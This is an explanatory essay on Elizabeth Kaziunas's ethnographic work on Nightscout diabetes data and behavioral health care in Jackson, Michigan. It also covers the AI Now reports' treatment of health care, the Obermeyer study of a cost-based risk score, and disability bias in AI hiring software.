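# Elizabeth Kaziunas on AI in Health Care and the AI Now Reports

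## Elizabeth Kaziunas and her fieldwork on diabetes data and mental health care

Elizabeth Kaziunas is an assistant professor of informatics at Indiana University Bloomington. She studies how patients, families and communities live with health data and the technology that produces it. Her faculty profile, Indiana University's *Elizabeth Kaziunas*, lists degrees from Macalester College, Yale and Syracuse, followed by a 2018 doctorate in information from the University of Michigan. She was then a postdoctoral researcher at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes AI Now as an interdisciplinary group at New York University.

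At AI Now, Kaziunas led the Algorithmic Care Project. AI Now Institute's *Elizabeth Kaziunas* describes it as a study of AI in health care generally, while the Ada Lovelace Institute describes a multi-year study of AI in behavioral health, the American term for mental health and addiction care. She also co-wrote AI Now's 2018 and 2019 annual reports and its report on disability. In 2022 she and two co-authors, Varoon Mathur and Caitlin Lustig, published *Disordering Datasets*, on the data behind attempts to predict mental illness. Before most of this work, she spent years doing fieldwork in Michigan among people who had to manage data as well as an illness.

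The background to that fieldwork is what scholars call datafication, which *Living with Data* defines as "the quantification of aspects of life previously experienced in qualitative, non-numeric form". In health, this means turning people's bodies, habits and care into records that somebody else can analyse. A parent who once judged a diabetic child's blood sugar from a few finger-prick tests and the look of the child's face may now get a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day.

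Kaziunas takes a sociotechnical approach to such changes. She studies a technology together with the people, institutions and rules around it because, in her view, it can't be understood in isolation. Her main method is ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among the people under study, watches what they do and asks them about it. Ethnography is good for finding work that no one has thought to count. It is poorly suited to estimating how common something is or whether a device leaves the average family better or worse off, and both limits matter for the two cases below.

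In an early study of a bone marrow transplant center, *Transition and reflection in the use of health information* (2015), Kaziunas, Buyuktur and colleagues combined interviews with a multi-year ethnography to describe how caregivers, mostly parents, handled medical information during a child's treatment. Her doctoral research, which drew on three field sites, broadened this interest into a general criticism of design. She argued that most personal health technology follows one of two models. Large "patient-centered" systems are built around the clinic, and commercial self-care products such as fitness trackers try to change one person's behavior. Both models largely leave out the relatives, friends, machines and local services that a chronically ill person depends on.

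### Nightscout

Type 1 diabetes is a hard test for any theory of self-care. The body stops making insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, so the patient has to supply it by injection or pump. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar enough to cause a seizure or unconsciousness, and too little lets it rise to harmful levels. When the patient is four years old, someone else has to monitor those levels.

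*A Patient-Designed Do-It-Yourself Mobile Technology System for Diabetes* (Lee, Hirschfeld and Wedding, 2016) traces Nightscout to February 2013, when the parents of a boy newly diagnosed with diabetes started using a continuous glucose monitor. They relied on the readings at home but couldn't see them while he was at school, because no commercial product could send them that far. His father, a programmer, wrote code that did. After he announced this on Twitter, other parents and patients with technical skills contacted him, and the group soon released the software as free, open-source code.

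A small sensor under the child's skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, and a transmitter on top of the sensor sends each reading wirelessly to a handheld receiver. In the manufacturer's design, only a person near the receiver could see the reading. Nightscout families connected the receiver to an Android phone through its USB port. Software on the phone copied each reading over the internet to storage that the family had set up with a cloud provider. A website displayed the stored readings to anyone who had the address, so a parent at work or a school nurse could check on a phone or smartwatch what the receiver in the child's backpack was showing.

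Nightscout's *Proposed Use* describes the system as a "secondary display" that does not alter the readings. It reports that the community advised families to continue their normal therapy and to keep baby monitors, phone calls and finger-prick tests as backups. Lee and colleagues list a broken USB port, a failed transfer to the phone and readings lost on the way to the watch among the early points of failure. A family that relied on the remote alarm could miss a dangerous trend, because the phone could stay silent both when the child was fine and when a cable was loose.

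Setting it up took skill. According to the Nightscout document, a parent without help had to download the source code, install Google's Android development kit, prepare the phone for debugging, compile the program and load it. Most people had help. Volunteers in the Facebook group CGM in the Cloud answered questions remotely and arranged in-person installation sessions. The group grew from about 40 members to more than 15,000 in the United States within 18 months.

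Assigning responsibility for the system was harder. When leading members contacted the US Food and Drug Administration in October 2014, the agency stressed that a single entity, even an unconventional one, should take responsibility for safety, which included testing code before release, tracking updates and watching for problems. Lee and colleagues report that by 2016 the group had started this work but still had no systematic monitoring and relied on what people happened to post on Facebook. It was also unclear who would be legally liable if the software failed, since hundreds of strangers had written it and helped one another install it.

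### Control, and the work that comes with it

Families had strong reasons to accept these terms. Microsoft's *Open source and the cloud* describes Carson Wedding, an 11-year-old whose parents had accompanied her on field trips for three years before she spent a day at an amusement park with her school band and without them. In the same piece, Ben West, an early Nightscout developer who has diabetes himself, says the question "What's your number?" takes over a diabetic child's household and "contorts relationships between kids and parents". Once parents could see the number on their own screens, they no longer had to ask. These are a supplier's success stories, and Microsoft had given the community 1,500 passes for its cloud service. Carson's father James, an engineer, later became unpaid president of the Nightscout Foundation and is the Wedding who wrote with Lee. The stories are still good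 evidence of what parents were hoping for.

Surveys of the same community suggest something similar. *A Next Generation Assets-Based Public Health Intervention Development Model* cites preliminary results from 1,000 Nightscout users, most of whom reported fewer episodes of high and low glucose and a better quality of life. A University of Michigan survey, *Real-World Use and Self-Reported Health Outcomes*, reached 1,268 households through the Facebook group and found that children aged 6 to 12 were the largest age group among household members with diabetes. Both rely on self-reports, and a Facebook group for enthusiasts probably includes few families who tried the system and gave up.

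Kaziunas and her co-authors studied the same world through fieldwork. *Caring through Data* (2017) used more than twelve months of ethnography and a survey to examine the worry, relief and family conflict that a constant feed of a child's readings can bring. A year later, in the more theoretical *Lived Data*, Kaziunas, Lindtner and colleagues questioned the idea that data empowers patients. Research on personal health tracking had mostly assumed that giving patients their data gives them control and, in time, better health. Based on ethnographic work with do-it-yourself groups that were opening up corporate-controlled diabetes devices, they argued that such technology also brings "radical dependencies" and new technical labor, with physical and emotional burdens.

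With the term "lived data", Kaziunas and colleagues propose counting more things as part of the data. They treat data as "an integral way of living" that exists only through a long list of things and activities, including bodies and needles, support groups on social media, legal processes, writing code and hacking devices. The ordinary view treats a glucose reading as a fact about the body, and the needle, the cable and the sleepless parent as only the means of obtaining it. Nearly every item on the list has a counterpart in Nightscout's history. For the legal processes, for instance, there were talks with the regulator, and members set up a foundation to protect volunteer developers.

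Nightscout parents no longer had to wait for the manufacturer to offer remote viewing, but they relied on volunteers to keep the code working and on a cloud company to store the readings at an affordable price. They also still relied on the manufacturer, whose sensor and receiver produced every reading. Only families who had a monitor could use Nightscout. Lee and colleagues cite one study in which just 11 percent of people with type 1 diabetes used a monitor, and another in which users had more education, higher household incomes and more private insurance than non-users. Joyce Lee, a pediatrician, also co-wrote *Lived Data*. In the medical journal, she and her colleagues had interpreted the project as a sign of patients' growing autonomy. The descriptions of autonomy and dependence are compatible, because patients can become more independent of a company by depending heavily on their peers.

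Nightscout created new work for families, but it also replaced a difficult routine. One father told Microsoft how frightening it was to rely on a nine-year-old to prick his own finger every four hours. An ethnography can establish that the new work is real and that designers had overlooked it, but determining whether Nightscout increased families' total burden would require measuring the work before and after.

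Later studies have partly measured it, mostly with commercial devices. A systematic review, *Intermittently Scanned and Continuous Glucose Monitor Systems*, describes a two-month study in Western Australia by Burckhardt and colleagues, with 65 parents and 46 children. About 70 percent of the participants used systems with remote monitoring. Parents worried less about low glucose, slept better, tested less often at night and reported fewer missed days of work. The children's own fear did not change, and eleven children stopped using the monitor, for reasons ranging from connection trouble to dislike of it. The sample was small, and because families got the monitor and the remote view at about the same time, the effects of the two can't be separated. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that more data must mean more anxiety. *Parents' views about healthcare professionals having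 real-time remote access* likewise notes that many parents of young children report less worry and better sleep with diabetes technology, but adds that people whose data others can see may feel scrutinized or judged.

Monitoring can ease parents' fear without reducing their work. Parents of 11- to 13-year-olds interviewed for *Data Sharing While Using a Closed-Loop System* often checked their children's readings, both during the day and when they woke at night. "I look at it constantly," one mother said. When a number began to drift, they phoned, texted or shouted up to the bedroom with instructions. Their children wore a newer system in which software adjusts the insulin automatically, but the parents still thought they needed to watch. This doesn't fit well with West's hope, because parents had stopped asking for the number but had started telling the child what to do about it. Kaylor and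 Morrow surveyed American caregivers about lost sleep and alarm fatigue (the state in which people stop responding to alarms because there are so many) and concluded that parents who use these monitors need more support.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they first appear to. The questionnaires mostly measure fear, sleep and satisfaction, and many parents improve in these areas. *Lived Data* is about labor and dependence, which can increase even as fear decreases.

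Remote monitoring has since become common. A commercial product that showed readings on a phone was on sale by 2016. According to *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (2026), a long-term study of people who use diabetes systems, continuous monitoring, with its alerts and predictions, has reshaped how patients look after themselves. The study also credits research on lived data and care work with revealing emotional labor and tinkering that clinical evaluations miss. Breakthrough T1D, a British charity, still lists Nightscout as a way to see readings from afar in its guidance *Open source and DIY systems*, last reviewed in December 2025. The charity warns that such tools are unregulated and can pose a risk to life, and it does not recommend them. Britain's National Health Service now supplies automated insulin systems to patients who meet its criteria, but some people still build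 their own because the official systems do not work with the pump or monitor they want or because approval takes too long.

### Behavioral health in Jackson, Michigan

Nightscout's first users included many programmers and engineers, who were well placed to repair a system that had failed them. In *Precarious Interventions* (2019), Kaziunas, Klinkman and Ackerman studied Jackson, a city of about 33,500 people 70 miles west of Detroit, where far fewer residents were in that position. Klinkman, Nease and Toll, in a presentation from around 2017 titled *'Co-construction' of community infrastructure to reduce health disparities*, put local unemployment above 11 percent and child poverty at 19 percent. Only one resident in three had any education beyond high school.

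The 2019 paper is an ethnography of how people there dealt with mental health and addiction day to day. Kaziunas and colleagues found gaps in health care delivery, along with the informal and often invisible practices residents used to get by despite them. Residents also faced economic hardship and had cultural concerns that clinics did not always meet. The researchers call the resulting web of relatives, neighbors, clinics, agencies and tools an ecology of care. They treat it as infrastructure, meaning that, like a water system, it supports other activities, somebody has to maintain it, and people tend to notice when it breaks.

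The city was trying to repair part of this web with a community health record. An ordinary medical record stays with the hospital or practice that keeps it, but someone with depression, an eviction notice and no car needs help from several organizations, none of which has a full record of those needs. Klinkman and colleagues describe a plan to address this problem in Jackson with a community health information hub. The record and the hub may not be the same system, but both were in Jackson in roughly the same years, and Michael Klinkman worked on both the hub and the paper.

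The hub was meant to connect medicine, behavioral health and social services. A person could answer a set of questions about social needs anywhere, whether at a doctor's office or a charity. One organization would then take the lead, send referrals to the others through the shared system and follow up on the results. The planners wanted "closed-loop" referrals, in which whoever makes a referral finds out whether the person received help. They also wanted the agencies to govern the hub jointly, with the medical system as a partner but not the owner.

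A small pilot suggests what doctors had been missing. Medical care managers made 95 referrals to navigators at 2-1-1, the telephone service that directs callers to local help. The referrals listed 240 needs, about two and a half each. Money was the most common, followed by housing, food and insurance, and then transport. The navigators found 67 more needs that were not listed in the referrals, and money was again the most common. The figures cover needs of every kind, so they are limited evidence about mental health in particular, but they support the paper's premise that treatment in a clinic is a small part of what keeps a person well.

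Such a project is precarious because it enters an already fragile web of care and places demands on the people who hold it together. Kaziunas and colleagues use the term "precarious intervention" to call on researchers who design for such places to attend to the collective labor that creates and maintains an ecology of care when the official infrastructure is broken. They also call on researchers to reckon with the burdens of "engagement", since the stakes are high and the burdens vary from one participant to another.

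The second demand goes against a habit in civic design, where planners tend to assume that more participation is better. The plans for Jackson show how unevenly the burden of participating could fall. In 2017 the hospital side was moving to a single commercial record system, with support from vendors and technical staff. Klinkman and colleagues note that about half of the smaller agencies and private therapists still worked on paper. A hospital joining a shared system has one more connection to build, while a charity with paper files would have to find equipment, training and staff time, and would probably take that time from the people it serves. Residents may lose some privacy. Someone who tells a trusted caseworker about a drinking problem might not want every organization on the network to be able to see it, and the planners did mark firewalls around behavioral health information in their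 design.

Co-design is expensive even for those who run it. Klinkman and colleagues recommend a staff of five to seven full-time posts, including one or two ethnographers, though they label their list "idealized". They name a community's stamina and trust as open issues, and say that the project has to give up control.

Klinkman's double role gave the research team an inside view of a civic project that outsiders would have struggled to get, but it also meant that one of the three authors was assessing an effort in which he had a stake. It is somewhat reassuring that the paper dwells on tensions and burdens when it could have advertised a success. A harder problem is how a designer should use the idea, which directs attention to hidden labor and uneven burdens but provides no way to weigh them against the harm of doing nothing. In Jackson that harm was not small, because without the pilot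 the 67 extra needs would have remained known only to the people who had them.

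## Health care in the AI Now reports of 2018 and 2019

The planners in Jackson wanted local agencies to govern their information hub together. The 2018 and 2019 AI Now annual reports, which Kaziunas co-wrote, mostly discuss systems that patients had no such influence over, because companies built them and governments or hospitals bought them. Ten people wrote the 2018 report and sixteen wrote the 2019 one. Each group signed its report jointly, so the passages on health care can be attributed only to the group, not to Kaziunas in particular.

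### Who answers for harm

In *AI Now Report 2018*, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) asked who is responsible when AI systems harm people and how those people can get a remedy. They found few answers and described a growing "accountability gap" between the people who build and profit from AI and the people most likely to suffer from its mistakes. The causes include weak regulation and secrecy. Companies use trade secrecy law to stop outsiders from examining their software, and even an agency that buys the software may not understand it.

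Their clearest example in care comes from Arkansas. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of home care a week after a nurse assessed her needs. In 2016 an assessor used a new proprietary algorithm, which allotted her 32 hours. Nobody explained the cut or gave her a chance to object. Hundreds of other disabled people lost hours in the same way. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state and won a ruling that the algorithmic program was erroneous and unconstitutional, but by then people had already gone without care. Whittaker and colleagues point out that a flawed algorithm can affect a whole population, while a biased assessor affects only their own cases. They also warn that governments, not their vendors, will ultimately have to answer for such failures.

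The other health examples are weaker evidence of harm. Reporters had obtained internal IBM documents describing "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatment recommendations from Watson for Oncology, which hospitals in several countries were testing. The system was still in its trial phase, and the report identifies no injured patient. The report also relays concerns that the US Food and Drug Administration was moving too quickly when it cleared an Apple Watch that detects irregular heart rhythms. It relays similar concerns about the privacy of patients' data in the transfer of Streams, an app for hospital staff, from DeepMind's health division to Google.

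Several of the ten recommendations relate to health. Whittaker and colleagues wanted governments to give existing agencies more power to audit AI in their own fields. They doubted that a national AI safety body or a general certification scheme would have enough expertise in areas as different as medicine and policing. They asked vendors to waive trade secrecy when selling to the public sector, and consumer agencies to apply truth-in-advertising laws to AI products. They also wanted more money for lawyers and community groups who represent people cut off from services. A lawsuit corrected the error in Arkansas, so that case supports this last proposal more directly than it supports stronger agencies.

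Most of the report is about topics other than health care. It calls for strict limits on facial recognition and on software marketed as able to read emotions from faces, protection for whistleblowers, and a full account of the data and labor behind each AI system. It also criticizes corporate ethics codes that nobody enforces.

### Health data in the 2019 report

*AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) gave more attention to people resisting AI, such as tenants fighting facial recognition in their buildings and students protesting technology companies' military contracts. It examined these coalitions and the harms they opposed, and made twelve recommendations. For accountability, it put more weight on pressure from workers and communities than the 2018 report, which had focused mainly on regulation and company governance.

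Crawford and colleagues began their section on health care by acknowledging that machine learning could already detect diabetic eye disease and some skin cancers accurately. But they noted that researchers had published little on how AI affects patients' health or their experience of care. Meanwhile, technology companies were inferring people's health from their walking, shopping, sleep and menstruation, which widened what counts as health data.

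The main example is Project Nightingale, a partnership between Google and Ascension, one of the largest nonprofit health systems in the United States. Google helped Ascension move its computer systems to Google's cloud and in return, according to Crawford and colleagues, gained access to hundreds of thousands of medical records, which it could use to develop AI products for Ascension and for sale to other health systems. A whistleblower reported that the records still identified the patients. Microsoft, IBM, Apple, Amazon and Facebook had also made data agreements with health care organizations, and several such deals had led to federal investigations or lawsuits.

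Removing names does not fully protect patients' privacy. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets organizations share records more freely once identifying details are removed. Crawford and colleagues cite two studies showing that re-identification is technically possible. One linked two de-identified sets of records to build a fuller history of each patient, and the other reconstructed faces from de-identified brain scans well enough for facial recognition software to match them. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Google and the University of Chicago Medical Center alleged that Google had the means to identify almost every record the university had released.

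One of the twelve recommendations is therefore that lawmakers should require informed consent for the use of personal data in health-related AI. Consent would give patients a say before a hospital shares their records, whereas de-identification is only meant to limit the harm afterwards.

In discussing clinicians, Crawford and colleagues relied mainly on what medical bodies had published that year. European and North American radiology societies warned that software might steer doctors toward decisions that served a quality target or a profit without helping the patient. They also expected administrators to treat radiologists as a source of data. The physician Eric Topol doubted that AI would relieve burnout unless doctors organized to influence how hospitals used it. Crawford and colleagues thought physicians and medical ethicists dominated this discussion too much, and wanted to hear from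 patient groups, family caregivers, community health workers and nurses. Kaziunas's fieldwork involved much the same groups. AI Now has since taken up part of the suggestion, and its *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* describes research on nurses who work with note-taking software and with sensors that detect patients falling out of bed.

The section ends with bias, which Crawford and colleagues argue more data cannot always correct, because someone has to understand the social conditions that produced the existing data. Their example is Optum's algorithm for finding high-risk patients. They describe it as based on the number of medical services a person used, but the study that exposed its bias, published two months before the report, found that it predicted costs.

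### An algorithm that predicted spending

That study is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019). Many American hospitals run programs that offer patients with complex illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose candidates. The algorithm in the study used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending the next year. The hospital used this prediction as a score for medical need. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor for consideration.

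Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern.

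Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients can have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence of mistrust between Black patients and the health system and of bias among doctors. Because less money was spent on their care, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to reach the same predicted cost.

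To estimate how many places Black patients lost as a result, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This increase is the study's best-known result, but it was simulated and not produced by a working algorithm.

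A second experiment is closer to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new models on the same inputs and changed only the label (the outcome each model learned to predict). They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
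|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Using the health label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, which matters to a hospital that runs the program partly to save money.

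When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

### What the label change means for the reports' argument

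Whittaker and colleagues had warned that mathematical formulas for fairness, without a framework for social context and history, "will almost inevitably miss key factors". Even so, the label change is strong evidence that technical repair can work. The researchers kept the same patients, inputs and training method, and changing the target removed most of the measured gap. They concluded that label biases are fixable.

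Yet the usual fairness tests would not have shown that the label needed changing. One test described in the 2018 report requires a model to ignore race, and this algorithm did not use race as an input. Another, calibration, requires that people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. The algorithm roughly met this standard when the outcome was cost, but failed it when the researchers substituted illness. To make that substitution, they had to know that spending reflects need less accurately for some patients than for others, which no formula could have shown them. The AI Now authors looked to medical sociology, nursing and public health for this kind of knowledge. The reports were right about where it comes from, but they underrated how much a technical fix can do once somebody has it.

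The new label can also be biased. A chronic condition enters the record only after a diagnosis, so patients who rarely see a doctor can still look healthier than they are.

Human review provided little protection. After doctors had considered the scores, 19.2 percent of the patients the hospital enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had selected randomly among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level.

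Later work supports the claim that more data cannot always correct bias. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved that an extra input can make a model worse at predicting what its users care about while improving its prediction of the label. For a single input with a linear effect on the prediction, this happens when, with the other inputs held fixed, the input is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Suppose two patients had identical medical bills last year, but only one lives next door to a specialist clinic. Easy access raises that patient's spending, so he or she was probably less ill than the other patient. Adding the address to the model would correctly raise its forecast of that patient's spending next year but wrongly raise its estimate of the patient's need.

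The proof also shows a limit to how far developers can automate the repair. Checking the condition requires knowing how an input relates to true need, and most datasets don't record true need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a partial remedy, a metric called AEquity. Its developers tested it on the same problem with a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, only 3 percent of the available data. They report that it could identify the least biased of the three labels, though someone still had to supply those labels.

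### US rules since the reports

Two federal rules have since put ideas like those in the reports into practice. The first fits the recommendation that agencies should regulate AI within their own fields. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services explicitly extended this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the term covers software as well as a paper flowchart for sorting emergency patients.

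Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organizations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty would cover the algorithm in the Obermeyer study because it used age and sex. But a hospital that examined only the inputs would have seen that race was absent and could have missed the real problem, the label the algorithm was trained to predict.

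In October 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi struck down this rule's provisions on gender identity. The provision on decision support tools is not among the voided provisions listed in the Federal Register notice (2026), but how actively the government will enforce it is less certain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described the department's intentions as unclear after a reorganization and the removal of online guidance. In June 2026 HHS promised to keep enforcing the rule's protections on race, age and disability, but its announcement did not mention algorithms.

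The second rule resembles the 2018 call for an account of the data and components behind an AI system. From the start of 2025, developers of certified health record software had to supply a "model card" for predictive tools. In a letter about the requirement, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these cards to nutrition labels. If a card had clearly stated the predicted outcome, a hospital could have learned that its risk score was a forecast of spending.

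The federal office for health information technology has since proposed dropping the model card requirement. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) dates the proposed rule December 29, 2025 and gives February 27, 2026 as the deadline for comments. The proposal would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, one of them by deleting that requirement entirely. Healthcare Dive reports that the office considered the criteria it wanted to overhaul to be already established in the market, duplicative or too burdensome for companies. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office cited the cards' lack of demonstrated clinical utility, though they had been required for only about a year and there had been little time to show it.

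Neither rule gives patients the control over their records that the 2019 report called for. The first imposes duties on hospitals and the second on software developers, and neither requires a patient's consent. A strict consent requirement would also have a drawback for the report's other aims. Obermeyer and his colleagues needed the records of almost 50,000 people to find the bias. If the hospital had needed permission from each of them, the patients with the least trust in the health system might have been the most likely to refuse, leaving the researchers with less data on the people the algorithm had failed.

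## The 2019 report on disability and AI bias

The researchers who found racial bias in the hospital algorithm could compare Black and White patients because they knew each patient's race. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper et al., 2019) explains why it is harder to check how a system treats disabled people. The report grew out of a workshop that AI Now, Microsoft and New York University's Center for Disability Studies held on March 28, 2019. Thirty people took part, including disability scholars, AI developers and computer scientists. AI Now published the report that November. Kaziunas attended the workshop and is one of the report's eleven authors, but the report does not attribute any section to her.

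Earlier work on AI bias had mostly dealt with race and gender. Whittaker and colleagues argue that adding disability as another category would not be enough, and they begin with two ways of defining it. In the medical model, disability is an impairment, illness or disorder within a person, measured against a biomedical standard of a normal body. In the social model, it is the product of disabling environments and attitudes. If a man in a wheelchair can't get into a courthouse, the problem is his spine under the medical model and the steps under the social model. Whittaker and colleagues lean toward the social model but acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. They also note that strict versions of the social model can play down real difficulties, such as chronic pain, that removing barriers does not relieve.

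### How a system learns what is normal

A machine learning model evaluates new cases using patterns in its training data, and cases that fit those patterns poorly are outliers. The patterns include social attitudes. Whittaker and colleagues cite research that found a model for moderating online conversations rated text as more toxic when it mentioned disability. They worry most about systems that drive cars, screen job applicants or allocate care, because a person who is an outlier can lose a job or be in physical danger.

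The report cites Jutta Treviranus, a scholar of inclusive design who tested models meant to guide self-driving cars. She used footage of a friend who often pushes herself backward in her wheelchair, and every model would have run her over. Treviranus was told that the models were immature and could not yet recognize people in wheelchairs. When she later tested improved versions, they gave the same result with greater confidence. She presumed that they had learned how wheelchairs usually move and so predicted the wrong direction for her friend.

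Whittaker and colleagues conclude from this that no amount of additional data can solve the problem, which goes too far. More footage of typical wheelchair users could make a model predict the wrong direction with higher confidence, but footage of people who travel backward might well correct it. The story is also an anecdote, with no named product or error rates. Still, it illustrates how a system can improve on average while getting worse for an unusual person.

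Developers can't easily list the unusual people in advance. Disability includes asthma, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, as well as blindness and paralysis. Some conditions come and go within a day, and many are rare or invisible. A common fairness test sorts people by one variable, such as skin color, and checks whether the system is equally accurate for each group. Sorting people by disability in this way would put people with little in common into a single "disabled" group.

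Culture also affects who receives a diagnosis. A Stanford team built a tool that helps diagnose autism from parents' videos of their children. People tag certain behaviors in the videos, and an algorithm makes a prediction from the tags. When the team worked with researchers in Bangladesh to try the tool, the taggers did not speak the children's languages. The resulting algorithms relied less on verbal interaction than the American versions, and more on behavior such as eye contact. A child whose difficulties showed mainly in speech might therefore go unnoticed. Whittaker and colleagues do not say how many false diagnoses or missed cases this would cause.

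### A job interview scored by software

The report's most detailed case is HireVue, a company that sells video interviewing software to large employers. In 2019 its system analyzed an applicant's speech patterns, tone of voice and facial movements. HireVue worked with each client to build a model of a successful worker from employees the client had rewarded and promoted. The system then recommended which applicants should get a follow-up interview. Whittaker and colleagues cite a warning that this method would discriminate against people whose face or voice is affected by deafness, blindness, a speech disorder or a stroke. The warning was inferred from how the software worked, and nobody had measured the effect.

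An applicant who lost out this way would have trouble proving it. Showing a pattern of discrimination requires results from many candidates, which the employer has no reason to share, and the applicant may not know that software scored the interview. The report concludes that this makes the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main US law against disability discrimination, extremely difficult to enforce in AI hiring.

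HireVue had also sought to patent a way of detecting disability from speech and mannerisms, with the stated aim of reducing bias by adjusting disabled applicants' scores. Whittaker and colleagues object that the system would diagnose people without their consent, and that an employer could just as easily use the result to reject them.

HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from new assessments early in 2020, because video added little now that its language analysis had improved. EPIC (2021), a privacy group that had filed a federal complaint about the software, pointed out that HireVue also acknowledged the public outcry. The objection about speech still applies to those assessments, though the one about faces no longer does.

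The American Civil Liberties Union made that objection in its *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman. She had worked five tax seasons at the software company Intuit and earned a bonus every year. When she applied to become a manager in 2024, Intuit required a HireVue interview. According to the complaint, HireVue's platform can automatically transcribe an applicant's speech and score the transcript. The complaint cites a study in which speech recognition got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. D.K. asked for human captioning so that she could follow the questions, and the complaint alleges that Intuit did not provide it. Intuit rejected her and advised her to "practice active listening."

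These are allegations, but D.K. was unusually well placed to make them. She had served on Intuit's accessibility team and knew that another of its systems had misheard her accent and lowered one of her performance scores. An outside applicant would have known much less, which supports the report's point about enforcement. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) also asked California's civil rights agency to investigate Emotify, a hiring test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions, much as in diagnostic tests for autism. Sunil (2026) reports that Workday will face disability discrimination claims in court over its AI-driven HR software. Disabled applicants can therefore bring cases, although neither a complaint nor a lawsuit is a finding that the software discriminates.

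### Better data, and what it costs the people in it

Treviranus and Shari Trewin, an IBM researcher who also attended the workshop, belonged to a group that took a more practical approach. Two months before the AI Now report, Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019) published *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, a guide for developers. It mentions a wheelchair user who travels backward, apparently the same woman, but treats her as someone engineers must ensure the system recognizes.

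Under the guide, a development team should first identify "outlier" individuals and involve them in the work. One might be a person who finishes an online test slowly because they use a screen reader, not because the questions are hard. The team then checks whether such people appear in the data and whether routine cleaning has deleted them as errors. Before release, it runs test cases with known correct outcomes. After release, users should be able to avoid the AI, correct the data about them and dispute a decision, and a person should be able to override the model.

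Trewin and her co-authors share the report's doubts about group comparisons. Such comparisons need enough people in each group, and a broad "disabled" category hides specific harms. For example, an inaccessible test website does not disadvantage wheelchair users but may completely block someone who can't use a mouse. The researchers prefer individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar outcomes. Even if disability and unemployment are correlated across a dataset, a lender should not treat an employed disabled applicant like an unemployed one. But someone has to decide what counts as similar. Income is an obvious choice for a loan, but it is much less clear whether a flat tone of voice should count in a video interview.

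This approach can repair a car that fails to detect a pedestrian, a timer that penalizes people who use screen readers, or a speech recognizer that mishears a deaf accent, but it can't make a bad measurement meaningful. Whittaker and colleagues say that no scientific evidence links a person's facial features, tone of voice and speech patterns to competence at work, so a system that read every face equally well would still not measure competence. Their approach gives an employer a reason not to buy such a system, but it is much less useful to an engineer who has to make a car brake for anyone in the road.

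The privacy objection is that such repairs require data about disability, which can do serious damage if it reaches an employer or an insurer. One workshop participant could not buy life insurance because of an anxiety disorder. Instead of asking disabled people for data, some companies have online pieceworkers guess who in a dataset looks disabled, which fills the data with stereotypes. Trewin and colleagues concede that removing names protects disabled people even less than it protects most others, since the only wheelchair user in a neighborhood is easy to identify. They suggest a technical standard that would let people specify who may use their data, for what purpose and for how long. They also suggest data cooperatives, whose members govern the data and share in any profit.

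Whittaker and colleagues mention a similar cooperative for rare illnesses in France, but warn that the model is riskier where people can lose their health coverage. The objection is therefore strongest for American hiring and insurance. It is weaker for the self-driving car, because volunteers could demonstrate different ways of moving without disclosing a diagnosis.

Even with perfect data, a cooperative would not give its members the power to inspect or refuse an employer's software. The report therefore raises the question of how to move from "inclusion" to "agency and control". With agency and control, disabled people would help decide what companies build and could contest the results. The report gives few details on how to make this change.

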